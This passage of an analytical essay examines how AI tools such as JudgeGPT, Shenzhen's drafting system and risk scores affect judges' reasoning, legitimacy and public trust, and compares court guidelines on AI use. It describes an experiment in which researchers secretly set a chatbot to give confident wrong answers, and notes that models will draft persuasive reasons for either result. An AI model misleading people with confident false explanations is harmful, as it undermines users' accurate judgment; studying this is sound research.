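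So the model was about as good a grader as a third lawyer would have been. But some of the gap comes from the control judges, whose later opinions won fewer than half of their comparisons. The researchers did not expect a general course on technology to make anyone's writing worse, so ties or the judges' choice of which opinions to submit may partly explain the low win rate.

The score also depends entirely on the text. If a judge asks JudgeGPT to tidy a clumsy paragraph about a lease, the score should rise even though the ruling is the same. It might also rise if she left out a correct impression of a witness because she found it hard to phrase, since the graders were not at the hearing and would not notice the omission. The trial therefore offers some evidence that judges set out their reasons better with JudgeGPT, but it cannot show whether those reasons replaced something else, such as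 an impression like that one.

The number of references to statutes and precedents, which the paper calls "legal arguments", is a more relevant measure. The estimated effect is about three fewer references per opinion. The range around that estimate includes a small increase, but a test of both JudgeGPT groups together suggests that some of the fall is real. A fall is surprising because Posner and Saran found that language models deciding cases alone tend to stay close to the written law, so judges who use them might be expected to cite more of it. Perhaps the course had made judges more careful about citations they had not checked. Citations are also only one kind of reason a judge can give, and a judge can explain a decision well with very few.

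### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

In the chat logs, an average of 40% of a judge's conversations with the tool were general questions about law or procedure, 17% were requests to improve existing text, and 15% were requests for new text. Another 12% were searches for statutes or cases, and 8% were questions about how to rule in a specific case. The rest included requests for summaries or translations and personal questions, such as how to become Chief Justice of Pakistan.

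Mehmood and colleagues also sorted the prompts by how much of their role the judges handed over. Nearly 60% were only requests for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the legal conclusion or the content and wanted JudgeGPT to write, edit or format the text. Another fifth were what the researchers call "substantive AI delegation", where the judge gave little more than the facts and asked JudgeGPT to assess the right outcome, produce the reasoning or write the order.

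One example concerns two brothers. One sued for an account of their late father's business, which he said his brother had taken over. The brother replied that their father had owned the land but he himself had founded the business. The judge summarised this in a few lines and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" JudgeGPT could explain who has to prove what. But the outcome probably depends on which brother is telling the truth, and only the judge could see them give evidence.

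Requests like this affected few cases. If a trained judge sent about 200 prompts in 40 weeks and a fifth of them delegated substantive work, that is about 40 requests, equal to less than 4% of the number of cases an average judge decided in that time. The logs don't cover other chatbots, so the true figure could be higher.

The tool course changed how judges used JudgeGPT as well as how often. Compared with judges who took the general course, they asked it for more editing and summarising and asked fewer general legal questions, which the tool course had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers. They also seemed more likely to decide for themselves and then have JudgeGPT write up the decision. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that training helped judges stay in control.

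This order of work protects a judge from anchoring because she decides before she sees a proposal, but it also removes the chance that writing will show her that a decision "won't write". In Liu's experiments, Chinese judges were more biased against a defendant they disliked when they delegated writing the reasons. Mehmood and colleagues tested for bias by scoring opinions for hostile language about women and favourable language about Islam, and found no increase. This is partly reassuring, but that measure would not detect dislike of a particular litigant.

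The logs are therefore better evidence of when judges sought help than of what influenced their decisions. They suggest that the course led judges to stop asking AI what to decide and instead have it put their own decisions into words. Newer models may do this more smoothly. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* calls the productivity gains a likely minimum, because GPT-4 predates models that reason step by step. Better models might also make a weak decision easier to defend.

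### Reasons on request in Shenzhen

In the Shenzhen court system, the judge enters a result before a language model drafts the reasons. In early evidence on this arrangement, Liu and Li found that the drafts always supported the judge.

Here the judge's own view, intuitive or not, determines the result, and a program with no view of its own then supplies the stated reasons. This is nearly the opposite of a shift away from situational judgment.

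The finding is about the drafts and does not show whether the judges would have ruled differently without them. In a useful experiment, researchers would enter both possible results for the same case file and ask experienced lawyers to compare the two drafts. If the draft for the weaker side were noticeably worse, a judge could treat a poor draft as a warning. If both were equally convincing, she couldn't tell from the quality of a draft whether she was right.

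### Accepting a wrong answer

A judge who asks for an answer, like the judge with the two brothers, depends on her ability to notice when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave tested this ability in their experiments on "cognitive surrender", using seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball question. In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot on each puzzle and 121 could not. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and a tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short, confident explanation.

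People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had one solved 71% of the puzzles it got right and 32% of the puzzles it got wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how far the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, like ten cents for the ball, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Those percentages include the many puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot, so the effect when they did was probably about twice as large.

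People with a chatbot were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for the others), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall noticeably as the number of wrong answers rose. In the later experiments, Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure, or paid them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. People still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

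There is little reason to think judges would resist the tempting answers much better. The Florida judges who took the original three-question test solved 41% of the puzzles, though their puzzles were different. Judges might be more suspicious of a chatbot, and in a real case they could compare its answer with two opposing briefs. But they would not get the feedback that some of Shaw and Nave's participants received, since judges seldom learn that a ruling was mistaken.

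Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot gave people an intuitive but wrong answer and an explanation for it, so those who accepted the answer could defend their error in words. The same could happen to a judge who asks a chatbot whether an apartment is habitable and receives a well-argued version of the answer she was already inclined to give. The study did not measure a move from intuition to reasons people could articulate.

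### Summaries and highlights

An assistant can also help without proposing an answer. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested this kind of help on 206 students from nine American law schools. The students read three complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits, about race discrimination at work, a broken company agreement and debt collection. One group saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, a second saw words shaded in blue, with darker shading for words that had more influence on the AI's summary, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

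The students with only the highlights finished in under 16 minutes on average, compared with more than 22 minutes for those without AI. The summary alone saved no time, and students who had both kinds of help were slower than those who had only the highlights. All groups were similarly accurate, answering between 85% and 88% of the factual questions about the complaints correctly.

The students also rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win and explained why. Neither kind of help affected their ratings, the length of their explanations, the complexity of their language, or how much wording they took from the complaint. These results therefore don't support the concern that an assistant influences a judge through what it selects, even though the highlights pointed students to particular words.

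The researchers used a fairly gentle test, however. They chose only from the 58 out of 100 complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had both rated good enough to publish. Each summary restated the plaintiff's allegation in a sentence and gave no opinion on it. The students also had the full text of each complaint, which gave only the plaintiff's side. With about fifty students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

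The ratings at least test whether AI help changed people's view of the merits, which the JudgeGPT trial did not do. But Nielsen and colleagues did not analyse the students' reasons, and some students could have reached the same rating for different reasons. The complaints were also paper documents about strangers, so there was little situational judgment for the AI to displace. A judge who hears the parties in person and then reads an AI summary instead of a file of several hundred pages has more of that judgment to lose.

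### Judges and risk scores

Judges have used a simpler kind of computer advice for much longer. In many American courts, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and the judge sees the score before deciding on bail or a sentence. Most of these programs use old statistical methods and a few recorded facts, such as age, the charge and past convictions.

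Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine*. They distinguish between recorded facts, things only the judge can observe (such as remorse or a gang tattoo), and noise (such as the defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness). Ideally, the judge would add information the program lacks, and the program would reduce the noise. Judges who simply adopted the scores would rely more on recorded facts and less on their own impressions of the defendant.

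The evidence suggests that AI recommendations influenced judges only to a limited extent. In a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether judges would see the recommendation of a widely used tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who saw it followed it about 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure the tool's influence, because they would often have reached the same decision on their own. The number of mistakes did not differ significantly between judges who saw the recommendation and judges who did not, whether the mistake was being too lenient with people who went on to offend or too strict with people who did not.

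Results elsewhere were mixed. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, aiming to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges responded to the score but often departed from it, more leniently for young defendants and more harshly for Black ones, and the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. The score's influence weakened over time. In Travis County, Texas, judges released more people without money bail after the county began providing scores, as the county had intended. In a field trial in Polk County, Iowa, some decisions became more lenient and others harsher, with no change in new offences.

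These weak effects may be partly because practitioners do not always act on the tools' results. Nielsen and colleagues summarise an earlier study, which estimated that about half of the practitioners required to use risk tools complied only formally, and often made decisions that did not fit the result. A judge confident in her own sense of a defendant could do the same. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research shows no general over-reliance on the scores, but they note that most of it covers only a few tools in American courts.

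These results are a poor guide to how judges will respond to language models. A risk score is a number or a short recommendation, and a judge can reject it without answering an argument. A language model produces reasons, usually in the style of a legal opinion, and she may have to find a flaw in them before she feels able to disagree. She may also ask it a question before she has formed a view, which is less likely in bail decisions because they are frequent and familiar.

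Laboratory studies suggest that an assistant may have less influence on someone who has already reached a view. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw the computer's advice, and changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the chatbot before answering, and they followed it most of the time even when it was wrong. The tasks were very different, though, and the contrast may partly reflect that people find it easier to defend a guess about a stranger than an answer to a puzzle.

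A study of 62 judges found that when they overrode a program's recommendations, some did better than the program and others did worse. The researchers also collected details from the case reports, such as homelessness, an address in another state and aggravating circumstances. These details helped to predict the decisions of the judges who outperformed the program, but not those of the others. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or violent charges involving an adult victim. The others tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will offend or miss court.

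This is some of the best evidence that judges can know things a program does not. However, the details were all in the case reports, so the better judges' advantage came at least partly from recorded facts that the program did not use. A language model that read the whole report could use those facts too. The study cannot show whether the same judges also noticed things that nobody recorded, such as whether a defendant seemed to mean an apology.

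## Would decisions resting more on stated reasons be more legitimate?

A judge who notices something nobody recorded, such as whether an apology was sincere, may decide more accurately but be unable to show that she did. If AI leads judges to rely less on such impressions and more on reasons they can write down, other people will be able to examine more of the basis for their decisions, but courts will lose some of what judges perceive.

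Whether courts would become more legitimate depends partly on what "legitimate" means. A court has normative legitimacy if people ought to obey it, and perceived legitimacy if they believe they ought to. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that legal legitimacy depends on both normative correctness and the social acceptance that comes from trust. A court can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Judges who secretly take bribes may still be trusted, and careful judges may lose trust by acquitting a man everyone believes guilty. Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy, so they can't settle whether courts ought to rely more on stated reasons.

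### What a losing party can do with a reason

Suppose a landlord loses a case about a leaking roof. If the judge writes that the landlord knew about the leak for months and did nothing, he can appeal and point out that the tenant never complained. If she ruled against him because he seemed callous on the witness stand, but didn't say so, he can't challenge that reason on appeal. He also had no chance at the hearing to explain that speaking in public frightens him.

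Lon Fuller, who devised the war memorial example, thought that courts are distinctive because they let the people affected by a decision present proofs and reasoned arguments. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, quote his warning that whatever destroys the meaning of this participation "destroys the integrity of adjudication itself". Deciding on an unstated ground takes away some of that meaning even when the judge's impression is correct, because the landlord argued about the roof and had no chance to respond to the judge's view of his character. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, takes a related idea from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this view, the state is entitled to force people to obey a judgment partly because somebody heard their reasons and answered with a justification they could in principle find reasonable,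 even though they lost.

Stated reasons also help people compare cases. If a judge imprisons fifty burglars and cites their previous convictions each time, a lawyer can ask why her client, who has none, received the same sentence. Schauer argued that a reason covers other people too, and this limits what a judge can do for a litigant she likes. The limit is loose, though, since the judges in the war crimes appeal wrote reasons and sympathies they never mentioned still influenced them.

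Some judges would welcome tighter limits. *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on the focus groups in which a British judge spoke of logic leading in the wrong direction. Twelve judges took part, eleven of them from the High Court or above. One participant thought that human involvement in most sentencing for minor offences was harmful, because it let each judge's slightly subjective preferences affect the result. Another hoped that AI would reduce confirmation bias when searching a large file, because "The AI doesn't know what you think the answer is." That is true only if the judge keeps her view out of the request. When Judge Rodriguez asked Merlin for examples of how an election law had limited speech, his wording gave his view away.

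A decision can be legitimate without stated reasons. Meliniotis points out that English courts will generally enforce an arbitrator's award that gives no reasons, if the parties agreed to do without them. But those parties chose a private process and knew what they were giving up. A criminal defendant did not choose his judge or the rules she follows, so he has a stronger claim to an explanation.

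### What judges would give up

Lawmakers who choose a standard such as "habitable" leave the weighing to a person. A judge who considers only what she can defend from earlier written decisions may gradually turn that standard into a rule the lawmakers declined to write, much as the models did with 24 hours' notice.

Meliniotis, who writes about construction disputes, describes the weighing as practical wisdom, the ability that Ralli connected with the judicial hunch. An adjudicator in a construction case may have 28 days to decide between two persuasive sets of arguments and two contradictory expert reports. Meliniotis says she must see which facts matter most and when a party's conduct should soften its strict contractual rights, and she must have the courage to commit herself while still uncertain. He thinks a language model cannot do this however accurate it becomes, because it has no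 view of its own to commit to.

If he is right, this is a good argument for having a human judge, but a weaker one for letting her keep her reasons to herself. A judge can use practical wisdom to pick out the decisive fact in a thousand pages and then say which fact it was. A demand for stated reasons conflicts only with the part of that wisdom she cannot put into words, and nobody knows how large that part is.

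A judge may also need to depart from the formal law to prevent an injustice, as with the tenant who sent her renewal notice a day late from a hospital bed. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026) argues that human judges can show mercy, and can search more deeply when the cases cited to them do not seem to give the right answer. Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, was responding to his former court's test of Learned Hand, a program that drafts tentative rulings.

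Kralik's example of creative judging is Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept a crew member on board. He reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would cause. As Kralik says, Hand went beyond the existing cases, but later judges could use his idea because he wrote it down, even putting it into algebra. If he had ruled against the owner because leaving a barge empty felt wrong, they would have learned very little from him. Similarly, a merciful ruling for the tenant in hospital helps the next tenant only if the judge explains what excused the delay.

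### Many judges or one assistant

Kralik also defends disagreement between judges. Trial judges regularly face questions that no higher court has settled, and he thinks their different views make the eventual answer better informed. The head of the company that makes Learned Hand hopes people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California, but Kralik considers a lack of independent thinking a worse problem than a lack of uniformity.

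Higher courts, however, can choose only among views that trial judges have written down. Kralik's argument therefore supports variety in judges' stated reasons, but not reliance on unstated ones. An assistant could make every opinion longer and better reasoned and still do the damage he fears if all the opinions used the same reasoning. Disagreement also harms litigants. Two tenants with the same lease may get opposite rulings until an appeals court settles the question, and few cases go that far.

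One of the British judges put the case for several judges in terms of accuracy, saying that a panel of five is more likely to be right than a single judge. This is true if their errors are independent. Suppose that a legal question has a better answer and that each of five judges has a 70% chance of finding it. The chance that at least three of them do so is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

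If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority decision is right about 84% of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of one assistant that is also right 70% of the time, the panel is right only 70% of the time. Following the assistant would improve the panel's decisions only if the assistant were right more than 84% of the time. Real judges share training and sympathies, so their errors are never fully independent and the advantage of having five judges is smaller than this. Where the law leaves several acceptable answers, none may be better than the others, but later courts can still learn from a split decision that the question was close. A judge in the focus groups asked how anyone could claim that an AI answer improved on a three-to-two Supreme Court decision with different reasoning on each side.

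Kralik also worries that a programming error could spread through an entire trial court. Meliniotis considers this the important difference between human and machine bias. Human biases vary from judge to judge, and a party can demand that a judge disclose a conflict of interest or challenge her for bias. A model's bias comes from its training and its developer's choices, and isn't the bias of any one person. Lopes (2025) likewise rejects the idea that bias is equally problematic in human and artificial decision-making. The difference is real, but it shouldn't reassure a litigant whose judge unconsciously dislikes him, because he has no conflict of interest to point to.

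### Whose reasons are they?

A draft from a language model may give reasons that had nothing to do with the judge's decision. The losing side would then spend its appeal attacking an argument that never mattered to the judge. This concern about candour is older than AI, since American judges often edit opinions drafted by their clerks. The British focus groups suggest that practice differs at the top of the UK courts. One judge said they wrote every part of their judgments themselves. An assistant might prepare a chronology or an analysis of earlier cases, but the judge would then read the cases and the documents. Most of the judges at that level agreed.

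If the legal realists were right, even a judge who writes every word of her opinion might not report what led to her decision. Most judges would be unable to meet a requirement that opinions accurately state the causes of their decisions.

Candour can also mean good faith. A judge is candid in this sense if she believes her reasons are true and sufficient, expects to follow them in the next case, and does not hide a ground she knows influenced her. The realists' findings do not undermine this standard. Meliniotis takes a version of it from Ronald Dworkin, the philosopher who believed that hard cases have right answers. In this version, a decision-maker must be able to say honestly that the result is her best judgment of what justice requires, given the law and the facts.

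A judge can honestly call the reasons in a clerk's or a model's draft her own if she has studied the draft and agrees with it. She cannot do so if she knows she ruled against a landlord because he was rude and then accepts a fluent paragraph about water damage. Writing that paragraph herself would be no more candid.

Using a model mostly makes it easier for a judge to fall short of this standard without noticing. A clerk who can find no good ground for a result will usually say so, whereas a model will draft something for either side. Kralik recalls that his last research attorney, a lawyer who did a clerk's work for him, learned his viewpoints and worked as an extension of his own approach, unlike others whose drafts he threw away because he "didn't need a third bad brief". A judge can get some of the same benefit from a model by telling it why she decided as she did. If she types that the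 tenant wins because the landlord admitted ignoring two phone calls, the draft can rely on that admission instead of a guess at her reasons.

A judge's stated reasons can limit a decision even if they are not what led the judge to it, as long as a precedent or statute settles the question. In a case that the law leaves open, an AI model can write a justification for either result, so the limit depends more on the judge's good faith.

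### Treating like cases alike

Suppose two burglars have the same criminal record and stole goods of the same value, so their cases look alike on paper. The judge gives one probation because she thinks his remorse is genuine, and sends the other to prison. If remorse matters to the sentence and she judged it correctly, she was right to treat them differently. If she was responding to the first man's accent, she treated like cases differently. Neither the second burglar nor an appeals court can tell from the file which happened.

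A judge who relies on unstated judgment can in principle still treat defendants equally, but she cannot prove in a single case that she has. If she writes down the reasons she can state, others can check at least part of her decision. For example, she might have believed one defendant and not another because the first had begun repaying the victim before his arrest, which the second defendant's lawyer can check. If her only other reason is the first defendant's tone of voice, she has good grounds to give it little weight, since judges rarely learn whether they were right about someone's honesty.

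Statistics can reveal some failures of equality. If a judge sees remorse much more often in white defendants than in Black defendants with similar records, something other than remorse is probably affecting her judgment. In Virginia, judges departed from the sentencing score more harshly for Black defendants. Comparing several hundred sentences can reveal such a pattern, which no single opinion would show. If the comparison found no racial disparity, it would show only that a judge's impressions did not follow race, not that they were accurate.

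Applying the same reasons to every case can also break the principle, by treating unlike cases alike. A court that requires 24 hours' notice from every landlord treats one with a burst pipe the same as one who wants to show the flat to a buyer and could easily wait a day. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote Anthony D'Amato, an American law professor who wrote in 1977 that computers would give "the same result on the same facts", regardless of a litigant's race or wealth, unless somebody programmed them to be biased. But a computer can use only the facts entered into it, so a litigant with a bad lawyer may still be worse off.

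Comparison works best when there are many similar cases, so the demand for stated reasons seems strongest in routine work such as ordinary sentencing and debt claims. The British judges mostly based their views of where AI was acceptable on what was at stake. One could accept an inexpensive AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see a role for AI in decisions to send someone to prison or take children into care, which call for an "intensely human judgment". But a judge's hidden prejudice also does the most harm when a parent may lose a child, so the seriousness of such a case is a good reason both to have a human judge and to require her to explain her decision.

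### What a judge must be able to defend

A participant in the focus groups said that "judges are personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name" and must therefore check all of it. Meliniotis separates this responsibility from legal liability. The law protects judges from claims for damages so that they can decide without fear, but a person who signs a decision still undertakes to answer for its reasoning and result. Meliniotis thinks that every legitimate decision needs a human author in this sense and a process that the courts can supervise. He treats wisdom, empathy and good writing as welcome but not essential, and so avoids claiming that human judges always have them.

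It is less clear what authorship requires. Requiring that the judge could have written the reasons herself would be too strict. An appeals judge with no scientific training may join a colleague's opinion in a patent case that she could not have written, and her vote is legitimate if she read the briefs and followed the argument. But agreement alone is not enough. The people who accepted a chatbot's wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem agreed with it, and many were confident it was right.

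A better test of whether reasons drafted by an assistant are the judge's own is whether she could defend them without it. She should be able to answer the losing lawyer's best objection and say how she would rule if the facts were slightly different. If the drafted rule is that a landlord is responsible for leaks he ought to have discovered, she should know whether that includes a leak behind a wall.

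Judges may lose this ability if they rarely use it. People who monitor automated systems tend to become less alert and to lose skills they no longer practise, though most of the evidence comes from tasks such as flying, driving and medical diagnosis. People also find a machine's errors hardest to catch in tasks they do badly themselves, which are often the tasks they most want help with. One of the British judges feared that junior judges who used AI to generate model answers would never learn to criticise its answers. Another said that reading the original papers sometimes turns up a document that does not fit, which a judge working from a summary might never see.

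Meliniotis would allow AI to do clerical work and, at most, to help express conclusions that the adjudicator has reached independently. He would not let it summarise the parties' arguments, identify the issues, weigh evidence or supply the substance of the reasons. He fears that an adjudicator who delegates these tasks will turn from an author into an editor, and then into a "mere publisher". The danger is greatest in hurried cases, when nobody has time to reconstruct the dispute from the original documents.

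The line he draws keeps the decision independent but, as in Shenzhen, a judge who uses a model only to express her conclusion will get no warning from it if that conclusion is bad.

The ban on summaries may also be too strict for some courts. A British judge complained that three quarters of a typical English judgment sets out the facts, the statute and the arguments, and wanted AI to write that part so that the judge could add the decision. This is fairly safe on appeal, where another court has already found the facts and both sides will notice a mistake. In a trial, the facts may depend on who is telling the truth. The county court judge called finding the facts the main part of the job and would not hand it over to AI.

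Meliniotis also argues more generally against AI help with the core of a decision, on the grounds that judges who say they can safely share judgment with a program will struggle to explain why anyone needs a human at the end, especially once the program is more accurate. Private arbitration has already moved some way in this direction. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The program summarises the claims, asks the parties to confirm the summaries, analyses the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and issues.

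Judges can share work with AI without being replaced by it. They have relied on clerks for generations without anyone concluding that the clerks should take over. But people do not usually evaluate judges by how often they agree with their clerks. If courts began to evaluate judges by how often they agreed with a model, their signatures would soon look like a formality.

### What people think is fair

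Researchers have studied perceived legitimacy by asking people to rate descriptions of court cases. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia published early experiments of this kind in 2022, using a large sample of Americans. Each participant read about a man who was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied at random whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered in the decision. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.

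Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. Ratings rose for both humans and algorithms when there was a hearing, and for algorithms when people could follow their reasoning. In some comparisons, an algorithm that offered a hearing or a clear decision was rated as fair as a human who did not. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Whether the judge understood John or gave him a voice explained less of the preference. But in some studies cited in *Algorithms in the court*, people thought algorithms less fair partly because algorithms have no intuition or subjective judgment.

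These results seem to conflict with what the British judges told Solovey and her co-authors. One said the catharsis of a trial lets the loser feel that he had a fair hearing and can move on. But the participants in the American experiments had lost nothing, and their reactions to reading about John's camera are a poor guide to how a father feels when a court takes his children away. The judges may still be right about the people in front of them.

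AI assistance bothers people much less than an AI judge does. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. Participants read about a human decision-maker, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to the University of Hong Kong's announcement of a talk on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026). Even a brief review made the assisted decision seem as fair as a human one, except among Black liberals, for whom the gap closed only partly.

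This result is worrying for anyone who hopes public opinion will keep judges careful. The participants hardly responded to the difference between checking a recommendation and approving it without scrutiny, which Meliniotis and the British judges consider large. A court could gain undeserved public confidence through the "human-washing" the researchers warn of, in which a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

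*Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) found that people rate judges who use AI lower, but only slightly. The researchers showed 1,800 Americans, a third each Black, Hispanic and white, a bail or sentencing decision by a judge who relied on expertise, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone. Participants rated the decision's legitimacy and fairness from 1 to 5. They also chose words to describe the judge, and the researchers subtracted the number of negative words from the number of positive ones.

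| How the judge decided | Legitimacy | Procedural fairness | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own expertise | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and AI tool | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI tool alone | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

The legitimacy scores are close together partly because most of the questions were about judges in general, and a single story will not change many people's opinion of them. The word score shows more clearly that people disliked a judge who left the decision to the tool.

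Fine and her co-authors conclude that Black participants were more open to AI in court, but they overstate how well their figures support this. Black participants gave judges higher legitimacy ratings overall (3.30, compared with 3.21 from white and 3.19 from Hispanic participants), but the statistical tests did not show that this difference depended on whether the judge had used AI. The Hong Kong announcement also reports that Black participants thought the AI-assisted decisions less fair than white participants did. Courts should be careful about introducing AI on the assumption that it will win the trust of people they have treated badly.

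Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the effect of stated reasons most directly. They asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate three government decisions, on an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a daycare place and a university application. A human or an automated system made the decision. Some participants saw only the result. Others also saw one of four things: a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, an explanation of how the criteria applied to this person, or an explanation of what would have had to be different for the request to succeed.

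Participants judged decisions fairer when given reasons about the individual case than when given general criteria or no reasons. Such reasons raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, largely closing the gap between the two. The decisions were administrative, not judicial, but the results suggest that courts would seem more legitimate if they explained their decisions more fully. However, the researchers wrote the reasons, and participants could not know whether those reasons had produced the decision. Plausible reasons that a model invented afterwards might well have worked equally well.

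Whether people prefer an AI or a human decision-maker also depends on the kind of dispute. Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, gave 1,384 people in Japan 46 one-sentence disputes and asked whether AI or a human should decide each one. On a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely human), divorce scored highest at 3.06, and a collision between drivers who had run a red light scored lowest at 2.46. Disputes between people who knew each other, and violent crimes, tended to score higher than scams, copyright infringement and breaches of regulations.

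In the first study, participants leaned towards a human in all but two of the disputes. A second study, in which 596 people used a five-point scale with a neutral option, ranked the disputes in a similar order, but participants leaned towards AI in all but divorce, child custody and helping someone to commit suicide. They leaned slightly towards AI even for murder. Fujita and Watamura conclude that people still preferred humans overall, but they compared the new averages with 2.5, the midpoint of the old scale, instead of 3, the midpoint of the new one.

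The change may be due to the scale or the participants. The researchers excluded 67% of the second study's recruits, many for misunderstanding the instructions, and the careful readers who remained may have been more comfortable with technology. How much people expected of AI also predicted their answers better than anything else the researchers measured. The studies give good evidence about which disputes people most want humans to decide, but poor evidence about how many they would leave to AI.

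Across these experiments, people object most to a machine that decides alone. They have little or no objection to a human who uses AI and keeps the final say, and they dislike the lack of a hearing whether a human or a machine decides. The researchers told every participant about the AI, so the experiments do not show how people react to undisclosed use. They also did not test reactions to an opinion drafted by a language model.

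People would probably object if judges hid their use of AI. One of the British judges thought that courts would lose public confidence if people suspected judges of "rubber-stamping a machine's answer". Kralik wants judges to tell litigants when they use a program that imitates judicial decision-making, and Meliniotis argues that English law already supports such disclosure. An adjudicator may not ask an old friend for a view on a live dispute without telling the parties and letting them comment, and Meliniotis sees no reason to treat a chatbot differently. His argument rests on the parties' right to answer what the adjudicator has heard, so it would hold even if the public did not care about disclosure.

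## Which rules and working methods keep the judgment with the judge?

Meliniotis would have judges tell the parties when they consult a chatbot, but English judges do not have to. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), they generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Courts elsewhere have different rules, but almost all forbid AI to decide cases, so the rules differ mainly on supporting work such as summarising, research and editing. An assistant can still influence a judge during any of these tasks.

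### What courts allow at each stage

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* summarises the guidelines that the Chief Justice of New South Wales issued in November 2024. Quebec's four courts adopted common guidelines for judges in August 2026, published as *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec). The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) went out for public comment in June 2026. They were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026).

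| Task | Quebec | England and Wales | New South Wales | India (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the file | Plain description only | Yes, but the judge must read the documents | No analysis of evidence | Yes |
| Find law | Only within a document the judge supplies | Not to find law she cannot verify | Yes, with checking | Yes |
| Propose a result | No | AI may not determine the outcome | No part in forming reasons | As advice only |
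| Draft the reasons | No | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | No | Needs special approval |
| Edit or check a draft judgment | No | No specific rule | No | Needs special approval |
| Tell someone about AI use | No stated duty | No general duty | Staff tell the judge | Court tells the parties if AI helps materially |

The Quebec entries are recommendations, and every use in the Indian column needs written approval in advance.

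Quebec's guidelines allow a strictly descriptive summary of a document or of testimony. The tool may report who said what and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction is sensible but hard to keep to, because a one-page summary of three hours of testimony leaves most of it out, and the tool has to treat what it omits as less important. The guidelines handle chronologies better, because the judge picks the events first and the tool only puts them in order. England instead requires judges to always read the underlying documents. This loses much of the time a summary would save, though the summary may still help a judge find her way around a file she has read.

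The rules differ most over finished drafts. Birss, who leads the English judiciary's work on AI, has Copilot check his completed judgments for inconsistencies. Judges in Quebec may use AI to correct the language of their other texts but not of draft judgments, and judges in New South Wales may not use it to proofread draft judgments. Quebec's main concern is secrecy, because a draft judgment reveals the judge's deliberations and the province's courts have no approved, secure tool. If the only concern were AI's influence on the result, Quebec's ban would be odd, since a judge who has written her own opinion has already worked out her reasons.

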